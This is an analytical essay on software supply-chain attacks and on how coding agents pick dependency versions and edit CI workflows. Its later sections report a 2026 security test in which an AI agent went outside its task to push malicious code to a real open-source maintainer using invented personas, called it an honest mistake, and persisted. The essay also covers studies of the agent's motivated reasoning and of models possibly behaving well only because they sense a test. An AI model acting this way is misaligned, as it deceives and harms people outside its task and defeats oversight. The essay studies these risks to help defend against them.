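Developers who merge an update without reading it may assume that the people who wrote the library checked each other's work. Imtiaz and Williams tested this assumption on the ten latest updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of the Rust, JavaScript, Python and Ruby registries, using data collected mostly in December 2021. Their tool traced the changed lines in a published package back to commits in its repository, then checked for evidence that someone other than the author had been involved. It could analyse 24,944 of 33,895 updates.

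In the median update, someone had reviewed 27.2% of the changed code. Only 11.0% of updates were fully reviewed, and 36.5% had no reviewed code at all. Just 9.0% of the packages had full review in every update studied. The medians differed widely between registries:

| Registry | Language | Median share of changed code reviewed | Updates with files missing from the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Python | 52.7% | 34.3% |
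| Crates.io | Rust | 42.9% | 1.9% |
| RubyGems | Ruby | 31.0% | 6.0% |
| npm | JavaScript | 5.9% | 34.7% |

The test for review was generous, since a commit counted if someone other than its author had merged or committed it, even without leaving a review. Such commits made up about 40% of those counted as reviewed. But the measure may understate review in npm, where many packages contain JavaScript generated from another language. The tool couldn't trace generated files, so it sometimes assessed little more than an update's manifest. When Imtiaz and Williams looked only at npm updates whose code the tool could fully trace, the median was still just 6.1%.

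The coverage figures exclude files that are in a package but not in its repository. Across the four registries, 20.1% of updates had at least one such file. As with the xz release archives, most seemed to have an ordinary explanation, such as code generation during packaging. But nobody could tell from the repository whether anyone had reviewed them.

Updates tended to get either a lot of review or very little. Imtiaz and Williams suggest that maintainers of small projects check what outsiders contribute but add their own changes without review. If so, changes from an attacker who steals or inherits a maintainer's account get the least scrutiny. Requiring review within the repository wouldn't have stopped the axios release, which the attacker published without changing the repository. The data are five years old and cover only popular packages, so current practice may be better or worse.

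### Which versions do coding agents choose?

A coding agent can install a malicious release just as a bot does. GitGuardian helped investigate one such case after a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a Python library for working with language models. A coding agent decided to update the lockfile of an experimental machine-learning project that used the library, and the update downloaded and ran the malware. The project was outside the company's security monitoring, and people discovered the infection only because of an unusual load on the system. Nothing in GitGuardian's account suggests the agent knew the release was malicious.

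There is more evidence on how agents choose versions in general. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a security flaw that was already public when the pull request was opened 2.46% of the time (924 of 37,574), compared with 1.64% for people (659 of 40,110). A safe version was available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Fixing them meant moving to a new major version, which may require rewriting code, in 36.8% of cases, compared with 12.9% for people's choices.

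Singla and colleagues also counted the vulnerabilities that the changes removed. The agents fixed 826 and introduced 924, a net increase of 98, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. These totals are hard to compare because the researchers did not know whether agents and people were doing similar tasks, and the human pull requests contained nearly ten dependency changes each on average, compared with fewer than two for the agents. The human sample may include many large updates, which would tend to fix more old vulnerabilities. Even without the comparison, the agents often missed a safe version that was already available.

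It is less clear how often agents add packages. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, used the same collection of pull requests but kept only those in four common languages. Of 26,760 agent pull requests, 1.3% added a new dependency, and 75.0% of the 2,128 dependencies added had a stated version. Twist and Zhang ignored lockfiles, so their count excludes the indirect packages that arrive with each addition. Singla and colleagues classified 45% of the agents' 53,277 dependency changes as additions, or about 24,000. They covered more languages and counted differently, but the gap is so large that neither number is a reliable estimate of how many unfamiliar packages a reviewer should expect.

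*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that dependency updates made up a small share of coding agents' security-related pull requests but had comparatively high merge rates.

In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, neither of the two agents chose an outdated version in any npm or PyPI run, mostly because they used commands that look up the latest release. No such command exists for the ready-made steps used in CI workflows, so the agents wrote those references from memory, and each agent's references were out of date in all 30 of its runs. Both agents also chose some older releases deliberately, to stay compatible with other software. The agent running DeepSeek once saw the latest version of a database connector and picked a much older one "for predictability".

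Sharma and colleagues built a tool that blocks any version of a dependency other than the latest and directs the agent to the latest one. With it, 39 of 42 outdated choices by Claude Opus 5.5 and 52 of 54 by DeepSeek were changed to the latest release. They have good reason to want this, because earlier research they cite found that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security problems. But between 00:21 and 03:15 on March 31, the latest version of axios, 1.14.1, was malicious. The tool would have rejected the safe version, 1.14.0, and recommended 1.14.1. An agent without the tool would have made the same mistake if it followed the good practice of looking up the newest release. Checking a list of known vulnerabilities wouldn't have helped in the first minutes either, because nobody had reported the release yet.

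### Why the diff does not show intent

In the axios attack, someone used the lead maintainer's name to publish malware and delete warnings about it, so the records seemed to show the maintainer doing both. Investigators could tell it was not the maintainer because the release had bypassed the normal workflow, the email address on the account had changed, and the maintainer could explain what had happened.

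When a coding agent installs a malicious package, the change itself may not show whether the agent knew the package was malicious. Suppose a developer had asked an agent to update a project's dependencies at half past midnight that morning, and the agent had looked up the newest version of axios, found 1.14.1 and installed it. Suppose a second agent had known the release was malicious and installed it for that reason. Both agents would have put the same version number in the manifest and the same new entries and fingerprints in the lockfile, and both could truthfully describe the change as an update of axios to 1.14.1. A pull request from Dependabot would have looked much the same, and the name on a commit is weak evidence of who made it because attackers have impersonated update bots.

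The availability of a better version doesn't prove sabotage either, since honest agents often overlook one. As an illustration, if agents chose a version with a known flaw by mistake at the rate Singla and colleagues measured, and deliberately, to cause harm, once in 10,000 choices, then 10,000 choices would include about 246 mistakes and one act of sabotage. A reviewer who treated every vulnerable version as sabotage would nearly always be wrong. The real rate of sabotage is unknown, and so is the rate at which honest agents install releases that are malicious rather than merely vulnerable.

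Records of an agent's work can help explain why it updated a dependency. Sharma and colleagues kept full transcripts of their runs, which showed whether an agent had looked up a version, recalled one from memory or chosen an old one for compatibility. These different processes could produce identical manifests. A transcript might also show that the agent had read a warning about a release before installing it, or that nobody had asked for the update. Transcripts are better evidence than the diff, but they aren't proof, because an agent's stated reason may be incomplete or untrue, and an agent that ignored a warning may have misjudged it.

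A team can remove the package and replace any exposed secrets before it knows whether the agent intended harm. If the agent acted in good faith, the most urgent task after that is to check other projects that installed the same release. If there is evidence that the agent chose the release to cause harm, the team also needs to review the agent's earlier changes, including those unrelated to dependencies.

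## What have edits to workflows and other configuration files concealed?

An edit to a project's CI workflow can do harm without anyone installing a malicious package, because the workflow already runs commands on a machine with access to the project's secrets.

The small web application with the date library might have a release workflow of forty lines. A few lines set when the automated service starts, one gives the job the publishing key, and the rest build the program and upload it. Changing one line can give the key to a different command or send users a different file. A thousand new lines in the application's calendar run only when someone uses the calendar, and only with the application's own access. StepSecurity points out that a workflow with the right permission can also obtain temporary credentials for a cloud provider, so one run may expose the systems that host the application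 as well as its code.

A workflow edit may also take effect before anyone reviews it. In June, when GitHub (2026) introduced restrictions on who can start a workflow, it explained that its service had until then used the version of the workflow file in the commit that triggered the run. An attacker who could upload a commit could therefore change the file and have the changed version run at once, even on a side branch that nobody had merged.

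Attackers have repeatedly disguised harmful edits to workflows and other configuration files as routine maintenance. In most of the documented campaigns, they used a developer's stolen credentials to make the edits directly, so nobody had to approve them. In those cases the disguise could fool only people who looked at the project's history afterward, which limits what the cases can show about reviewers.

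### Commits in a bot's name

Between July 8 and 11, 2023, attackers uploaded commits to hundreds of repositories, mostly belonging to Indonesian users, and made Dependabot appear to be the contributor. According to *Surprise*, by the software security company Checkmarx, the commits added a workflow that sent the project's secrets to the attackers after every later upload. They also added a line to every JavaScript file to steal passwords that visitors typed into the project's web pages. Checkmarx had not seen this disguise before. It thinks the attackers were relying on developers' habit of not checking Dependabot's changes.

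Anyone who opened one of the fake commits had good reason to doubt it. Its message was just "fix", and it added a workflow and changed the site's own code instead of proposing a new version.

The attackers got in with personal access tokens, which let a program act on GitHub as the account's owner without a second login step. Developers keep these tokens on their own computers. Checkmarx guesses that a malicious package stole them, but it could not confirm this. Its scanners detected the odd commits on July 24, more than two weeks after the first ones. It worked out how the attackers had got in only after some victims shared information about their accounts. Most victims couldn't have worked this out themselves, because GitHub showed the relevant logs only to enterprise customers.

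Checkmarx, which spoke to victims, attributes the malicious commits only to stolen tokens. CNCF TAG Security's *Fake Dependabot commits* reports that maintainers merged the commits, which would make the incident a clear failure of review, but it also mentions that the attackers stole tokens to upload commits directly. Checkmarx's account is better supported. If it is right, the disguise may have delayed discovery, but there is no evidence that it persuaded a reviewer to accept anything.

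On May 18, 2026, a much larger campaign, Megalodon, imitated build bots in general. SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack* reports that the security company SafeDep counted 5,718 malicious commits to 5,561 repositories in about six hours. The commits' author names resembled those of automated build accounts, and their messages described them as build optimisations or updates. Some commits added a workflow that ran on every upload and pull request. Others replaced an existing workflow with one that ran only when someone deliberately started it, so an uneventful build history didn't prove that a project was safe.

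StepSecurity argues that the method works partly because workflow files get far less security scrutiny than application code and because bot-like messages blend into busy repositories. Both claims are plausible, and the first fits what Kansab and colleagues found at one company. But Megalodon is poor evidence for either, because the attackers pushed their commits directly to repositories that did not require review. A report reposted on longform.social attributes most of the access to compromised credentials.

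Researchers found Megalodon through Tiledesk, an open-source program for customer chat. Its maintainer published several releases between May 19 and 21 without realising that the repository now contained a malicious commit. SafeDep traced the releases to that commit, whose author was "build-bot", and found thousands more commits by searching for its email address and a related one. The attackers never touched the maintainer's npm account. Comparing the published package with its repository would have revealed a mismatch in the axios attack, but Tiledesk's package and repository contained the same malicious file.

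StepSecurity probably overstates the danger to Tiledesk's users when it describes the backdoor as spreading to them through npm. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *MAL-2026-4228* (2026), places the malicious code in a workflow file inside the package, and GitHub runs workflow files from a repository's own workflow folder, not from packages the project installs. The clearest risk was to the secrets of Tiledesk and the other projects whose repositories the attackers had changed.

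### One campaign or several in autumn 2026?

In October 2026, news outlets reported credential-stealing workflows in tens of thousands of GitHub repositories. In November, they reported a separate campaign involving 4,837 hijacked accounts and tens of thousands of repositories. Researchers tracked at least two more campaigns in the same months.

The October reports concern GhostAction, an attack campaign. GitGuardian discovered it in September 2025, when the attackers stole 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories through workflows disguised as a GitHub security feature. The campaign returned at the end of August 2026. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) describes how the attackers used the account of pyxel's author to add a workflow to 27 repositories. Pyxel is a popular game engine. Eight hours later, the attackers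 used another developer's account to add the workflow to 318 repositories, including one belonging to Uber, in 16 minutes.

This time the attackers disguised their changes as a security audit. Each commit changed one file, and its message said it was adding or updating an audit workflow. The workflow instead collected the project's secrets and searched the files, including old versions, for credentials that someone had saved there by mistake. The commits carried the name of the account's real owner, so a colleague who saw one would have thought that a trusted maintainer was tightening security. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) reports that some of the repositories had been inactive for a decade, which suggests that the attackers went through everything each account could reach without choosing targets.

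Socket published *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) on October 9, and by the end of that day it had counted more than 500 accounts and tens of thousands of repositories. GitGuardian later put the totals at about 1,900 compromised accounts and more than 30,000 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (2026). The workflows in this wave tried to extract 3,174 secrets, or about one for every ten repositories, compared with about four per repository in the original 2025 campaign. The number of repositories therefore exaggerates the growth of the threat, since most of those added in October probably had no stored secrets to steal. However, the count of secrets may be too low, because it doesn't seem to include credentials found in old files.

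GitHub stopped the malicious workflow from running on October 9, and two more waves on October 10 and 12 extracted nothing. Some October victims had already been hit in the earlier waves. The attackers may have been counting on developers who had not replaced their stolen credentials.

The campaign with 4,837 accounts began on November 10, a month after GhostAction's peak. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) relays the findings of Aikido, the security company that counted the accounts and named the campaign wfx-loot. The attacker first tested whether stolen credentials allowed changes to a repository by opening a harmless pull request that appeared to add notes on a dependency audit. If the credentials worked, the attacker often uploaded a program that stole secrets, with a message about refreshing a build cache or adding a helper for the CI service. The attacker usually reversed the change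 within minutes and deleted the record of the run.

Reports of this campaign confuse its test pull requests with the malicious program. Aikido found the test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, but the program reached only thousands, according to StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*. The headline of Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* wrongly counts every tested repository as a recipient of the program. SafeDep counted 8,093 repositories with malicious commits, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* gives an updated figure of at least 1,835 repositories where the program ran, which is about 3% of those tested. These counts exclude private repositories, which the researchers could not see.

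A third campaign, Gheist, had been running since mid-September. In *Gheist*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) recovered more than 13,500 branches that the campaign's operators had planted through over 850 accounts. Each branch held a workflow, disguised as configuration synchronisation, that exposed the repository's secrets. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) describes another campaign, Testmetest, which also relied on stolen developer credentials.

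| Campaign | Active | Compromised accounts | Reach | Disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction (October wave) | October 7–12 | About 1,900 | More than 30,000 repositories | Security audit |
| Gheist | From September 15 | More than 850 | More than 13,500 planted branches | Synchronising configuration |
| wfx-loot | From November 10 | 4,837 | Malicious commits in at least 8,093 repositories | Dependency notes, build cache, CI helper |

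The dates of the articles also make it easy to mistake GhostAction and wfx-loot for one attack. Poireault's report on GhostAction appeared on November 9, a month after the events it describes and one day before wfx-loot began.

The campaigns shared victims. Accounts hit by GhostAction were significantly more likely to be hit by wfx-loot too. The wfx-loot attacker also inserted the malicious program into workflow files that GhostAction had left behind in over 100 repositories. Aikido still thinks different people were probably responsible. McCarthy and Ramati likewise treat Gheist as distinct from GhostAction, because the two used different files and sent the stolen data in different ways. They also found 57 Gheist accounts among Megalodon's victims from May. Stolen credentials circulate among criminals, so several groups could have used the same ones independently. The attackers clearly used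 different tools, but none of the reports identifies the attackers, so one group may have run more than one of the campaigns.

### Did the disguises fool anyone?

The attackers in GhostAction and wfx-loot didn't need a reviewer's approval, and their malicious changes weren't always small. The wfx-loot commits that claimed to refresh a build cache added about 1,500 lines to an existing workflow. Anyone who opened the diff would have seen that the message was false. But the change was often gone within a minute, so speed probably protected the attacker more than the message did.

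The test pull requests come closer to showing how people treat a routine proposal. StepSecurity found about 90% of them still open two days into the campaign. Two days is a short time, and many of the repositories may have had no active maintainer, so the figure doesn't establish that maintainers ignored the pull requests because they looked dull. In the more than 10,000 cases where the compromised account belonged to a collaborator rather than the repository's owner, the pull request was also a useful warning. The proposed notes were harmless, but the supposed author would have known nothing about them, so a maintainer who asked could have discovered the compromise.

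GitHub's own defences had mixed results. Since July 28, GitHub (2026) has held workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Every public Gheist run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was on hold and had not executed. The hold does not cover private repositories, where the attackers succeeded. In some companies, someone was using stolen cloud credentials within hours. The detection also misses some attacks in public repositories, since the wfx-loot program ran in more than 1,800 of them over three months after GitHub introduced the hold.

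Reversing a malicious edit did not always contain it, because some projects automatically publish a release when their code changes. The wfx-loot program got into a release of a PHP package and two releases of a Go module this way. Zorz notes that in the Go releases it was only in a workflow file, which Go never runs when it builds a program. Aikido advises treating any computer that installed or opened the PHP package as compromised.

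Security companies discovered these campaigns largely because the attackers made nearly identical edits in hundreds or thousands of places. Once researchers had one example, they could search GitHub for the rest. If a coding agent made a single harmful workflow edit in one company's private repository, there would be no such pattern, and an outside company couldn't search for the edit. Researchers exposed the autumn campaigns quickly, some within two days, but that isn't evidence that anyone would notice a single private edit as soon.

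Coding agents do have access similar to these attackers'. The wfx-loot attacker used valid credentials as a developer would, without exploiting a flaw in GitHub. Some of these credentials had been issued to an application that people had connected to their GitHub accounts, allowing it to act on their behalf. A developer who connects a coding agent grants similar permissions. If these include uploading workflow files, the agent can start a run with the project's secrets before anyone reads its pull request, whether it intends harm or has made a mistake.

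### Altered tools in unchanged workflows

Some projects lost secrets through workflows that nobody had edited. Workflows commonly use actions written by other people, and an attacker who alters a popular action can reach every project that runs it.

In March 2025 an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists which files a change affects, and moved its existing version labels to the altered code. Workflows that referred to the action by one of those labels fetched that code the next time they ran. The code exposed secrets in the build logs, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

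A year later attackers altered the action for Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* describes how the altered version took secrets from the machine that ran the build, and searched more widely on machines that companies operate themselves. GhostAction's fake audit workflow also relied on trust in security tools, but its attackers had to add a new file to each repository. Projects had already installed the Trivy action to improve their security, so the attackers only had to change what it did.

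GitHub (2026) cites the tj-actions and Trivy attacks as evidence that attackers now target build automation as well as the software it produces. Disguised commits such as GhostAction's left a new file in the repository's history that a reviewer could have read and objected to, but the victims of these two attacks had no diff to read. A team that reviewed every line of its own workflows would still have run the altered tools.

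The evidence was in the tool's repository and the records of what the build did. That is one reason GitHub (2025) recommends that workflows name an exact commit, which, unlike a label, can't be moved to different code. Choosing an older version, as the agents in Sharma and colleagues' experiment did, doesn't give the same protection, because an attacker can move the old labels too.

One type of attack can also enable the other. McCarthy and Ramati traced some of the credentials used in Gheist to earlier supply-chain compromises, including the Trivy compromise. A project could therefore run an altered scanner in March without changing anything itself, then in September find a workflow in its repository that seemed to come from one of its own developers.

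### Editor settings, build files and cloud accounts

After GitHub blocked the GhostAction workflow, its operators targeted developers' computers. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026) reports that in 94 repositories, the operators added a second stage that ran through the code editor VS Code. Many projects keep a folder of editor settings in the repository so that all their developers use the same formatting and shortcuts. These settings can also define tasks for the editor to run. The malicious program was disguised as a font file.

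Both parts had good cover. Editor settings seem to affect only programmers' convenience, so few reviewers would look for a security problem in them. Jia Tan's first patch to xz, harmless as far as anyone knows, also added an editor settings file. A font is a binary file, so its diff is as unreadable as the diffs of the xz test files, though a reviewer could still have asked why the project needed a new font.

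The change of method also put developers at risk. A malicious workflow takes the secrets a project gives its CI service, while malicious code that starts from an editor can take whatever is on a developer's computer, including credentials for unrelated projects. That code could remain on the computer after the project had deleted the workflow. The published count covers repositories that contained the second stage, and the number of developers who opened them is unknown.

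The same group also sent at least one maintainer a fake GitHub security alert about a login from Moscow. The linked page captured the maintainer's password and login code, then silently authorised an application that could change repositories and their workflows. The attackers did not pretend to be doing maintenance until they had this access.

Build configuration files can also hide malicious code. In many JavaScript build tools these files are programs, although developers tend to think of them as lists of settings. McCarthy and Ramati report that PolinRider, malware linked to North Korea, hides code in such files and had apparently infected some of Gheist's victims. On October 19 and 20, three of those victims uploaded commits that contained it. They probably didn't know, since the malware was already on their machines and altered what they uploaded.

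In 771 of the repositories that SafeDep counted in the wfx-loot campaign, the attacker added an install script to the project's manifest. The script would run when a developer downloaded the affected version and installed its dependencies as usual. Manifest edits are among the least surprising changes in a repository, but a routine update would have changed only a version number.

Some of the most lasting changes were made outside any repository. If the wfx-loot program obtained cloud credentials, it was designed to change the access settings of the victim's cloud account so that the attacker could return even after the victim had replaced every stolen secret. Someone has to find and remove each of these settings separately. Teams can notice such a change if they keep their cloud settings in deployment files and regularly compare those files with the live account. The reports describe no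 case in which the attackers concealed this kind of change in an edit to a deployment file.

In the account of Gheist and Testmetest, Smith also calls the configuration of AI coding assistants a blind spot. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that most reviewers in their sample did not examine instruction files closely.

### Is there a documented case involving a migration?

None of the incident reports discussed here describes harm hidden in a configuration migration, which converts a project's settings to a new format or moves them to a different tool. PolinRider comes closest because it puts code in build configuration, but it adds that code to existing files rather than migrating them. The xz attacker's sabotage of a build setting and the request to change the project's OSS-Fuzz settings were also small edits to existing configuration.

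This absence is only weak evidence that migrations are safe. The campaigns of 2026 were discovered because attackers repeated the same edit across many repositories. A migration is specific to one project, so searching for copies would not reveal a harmful one.

The reasons to worry about migrations are arguments about how people review them, and no incident yet supports them. One reason is the size of the diff. When a team moves its build from one CI service to another, the diff typically deletes the entire old file and adds an entire new one, without showing which settings have survived. A restriction missing from the new file appears only as one deleted line among hundreds, most of which have an equivalent in the new file.

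A migration is harder to review because the reviewer has to understand both formats, and often nobody on the team has used the new one before. The defaults may also differ, so a limit that the old service applied automatically has to be written out for the new one. An honest author could easily overlook this, and the result would look the same as a deliberate omission. Kansab and colleagues found that changes to build settings and configuration received almost no recorded review. This makes the concern more credible, but the finding covers such changes in general and doesn't show how reviewers treat a large migration.

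Migrations may offer less cover than dependency updates. A project might change its build system once in several years, so people discuss and plan the change. It often breaks something, and developers then study the new files closely. If a standard tool did the conversion, a reviewer can run the tool again and examine only the differences, much as the Rust developers interviewed by Gamage and colleagues regenerate a lockfile.

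An outsider with a stolen token has little use for a migration, because a one-file commit works immediately in any repository. But developers ask coding agents to do migrations because the work is long and tedious, and an agent with that task has a legitimate reason to rewrite every line of a workflow in a single pull request. The argument that bulk and unfamiliarity can hide harmful changes therefore applies more strongly to agents than to the attackers behind the 2026 campaigns.

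## Have coding agents hidden harmful changes in ordinary work?

The best-documented case of an AI agent hiding harmful code in an ordinary-looking change comes from a security test in July 2026. The agent offered a real open-source project a working bug fix that also contained malicious code. Nobody had asked it to deceive anyone, but the test was very different from routine maintenance.

### The incident at the AI Security Institute

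The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well new AI models can carry out cyberattacks by asking an agent to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In July, AISI ran seven models on two such networks, 122 times in all. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity.

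Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in the remaining 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

In that run, Mythos 5 first tried the permitted routes into the simulated network and failed. It then searched GitHub for software the network might download and chose a repository whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It opened a pull request containing both the bug fix and the malicious code, and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, much as someone apparently did in the xz attack.

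An outside developer suspected the code, opened it in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent called the problem an honest mistake and kept trying. The maintainer refused the change, but the agent continued until its run reached the maximum length. AISI found no resulting harm. It learned of the pull request on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped every run within an hour.

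Red Sky Alliance adds that the reviewer had a chance to catch the code only because GitHub holds the automated checks on a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer approves them. A coding agent working through an established contributor's account would not face that delay. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

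Mythos 5 wrote the malicious code itself and presented the change as helpful. But in its reasoning it called the people it targeted "personas", meaning characters that AISI had invented for the exercise, so it may not have believed the maintainer was a real person.

### Did the agent think its targets were real?

AISI and Anthropic each published a study of the incident on October 23, 2026. AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change. During a long task, an agent regularly summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another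 program simulating the internet, or asked it questions about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still continued the attack, or its preparations for it, in all 25 replays with all 16 additions.

*AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (Tech Times UK, 2026) points out that the researchers asked their questions separately from the attack runs. Given the same information, the model answered correctly when questioned and attacked when working on its task, but the result doesn't show that it admitted the harm and then attacked in the same run. Asking an agent what it is allowed to do may therefore tell a team little about what it will do.

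Explicitly telling the model not to attack worked much better than giving it facts from which it could have inferred this. When the summary also contained a section saying not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues still find this worrying, though they note that such instructions would normally come from the user or operator, not from the agent's own summary.

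Anthropic also replayed the run, and its results suggest that the timing of a warning matters. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays. That rate fell to 13% when researchers inserted observations about the risk to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers added that the developers were real and the approach was wrong.

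Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. The most common was that the repository contained an instruction file for a coding agent, which the model cited as a sign of a planted target, although many human developers keep such files. Other justifications were circular. The model argued that because the exercise must have a solution and every other route seemed blocked, this route must be the intended one. In some answers, it cited the year 2026 as evidence of a simulation.

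Every invalid justification supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training may have favoured conclusions that help a model finish its task. They had no access to details of the model's training and describe their evidence about its role as indirect. A simpler explanation is that models often work in simulated exercises and have come to expect them. But as the task went on, Mythos 5 claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated, without evidence to support the change, and a fixed expectation would not explain that increase. According to Tech Times UK, AISI also cautions that the reasoning may have justified a plan the model was already following rather than caused it.

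Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. A transcript may therefore show a harmful action without any sign that the agent had bad intent or considered the consequences.

### How other models behaved

AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was limited to one run. In each, a model attempted a hacking challenge with a stated target after earlier attempts had failed. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, such as an open-source maintainer.

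| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
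| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged the attack to be wrong or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly thought the attack would not work. GPT-5.5 might therefore try more often where an attack is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model ran out of room for more text.

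GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to interpret. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that it attacked more often than the two earlier OpenAI models. But in 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it may behave differently when it takes a situation to be real. Its attacks were still outside the task it had been given.

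AISI and Anthropic agree that newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 but differ on the likely reason. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the attack in 0% to 13% of attempts. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often.

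The published evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. The newer models' stated reasons for holding back are what good training should produce, but a model that suspected a test might give the same reasons. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the system card that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a choice. It found strong signs in 43% of transcripts from its behavioural audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changes as a result. That estimate is needed to decide between the two explanations.

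The rates also depend heavily on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes another Anthropic assessment, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5.1 attempted a delivery in 0.3% of runs. Mythos 5.1 had the lower rate in both tests, but neither percentage predicts what an agent would do in a real repository.

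### How much does a hacking test show about maintenance?

A fair objection is that AISI asked the agents to attack something. An agent told to break into a network is already looking for weaknesses and writes malicious code as part of the job, while an agent updating a date library has no comparable reason to write any. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their findings come from cybersecurity challenges and provide no evidence on how far they apply elsewhere.

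In a separate AISI study closer to everyday programming, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage. The study doesn't cover Mythos 5, the model with the worst record, because it was published in April, before that model's release. But its result is a reason not to apply the 60% figure to agents doing ordinary work.

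The setup also made the behaviour more likely, because some of AISI's instructions mistakenly put the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with this fault. The fault doesn't explain all the unsanctioned actions, because AISI also saw them in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

The classifiers were off as well, and AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available, which is mostly reassuring. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, the generally available model. A small number of real users therefore work with fewer safeguards than the general public.

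The most important limitation of this incident as evidence about routine maintenance is that the agent used a bug fix as cover. A bug fix changes how a program behaves, so a maintainer has a reason to read it, especially when it comes from a stranger. The incident doesn't show whether the same code would have passed review in a lockfile or workflow edit, or whether an agent would choose a maintenance chore to hide something in.

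Other critics doubted the motives behind the tests, and some suggested that developers publicise rogue behaviour to market powerful models or to bring about rules that would hold back open-source competitors. In *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea of a conspiracy and blames poor security. His explanation fits the evidence better, since AISI admitted that it hadn't monitored its own test closely enough.

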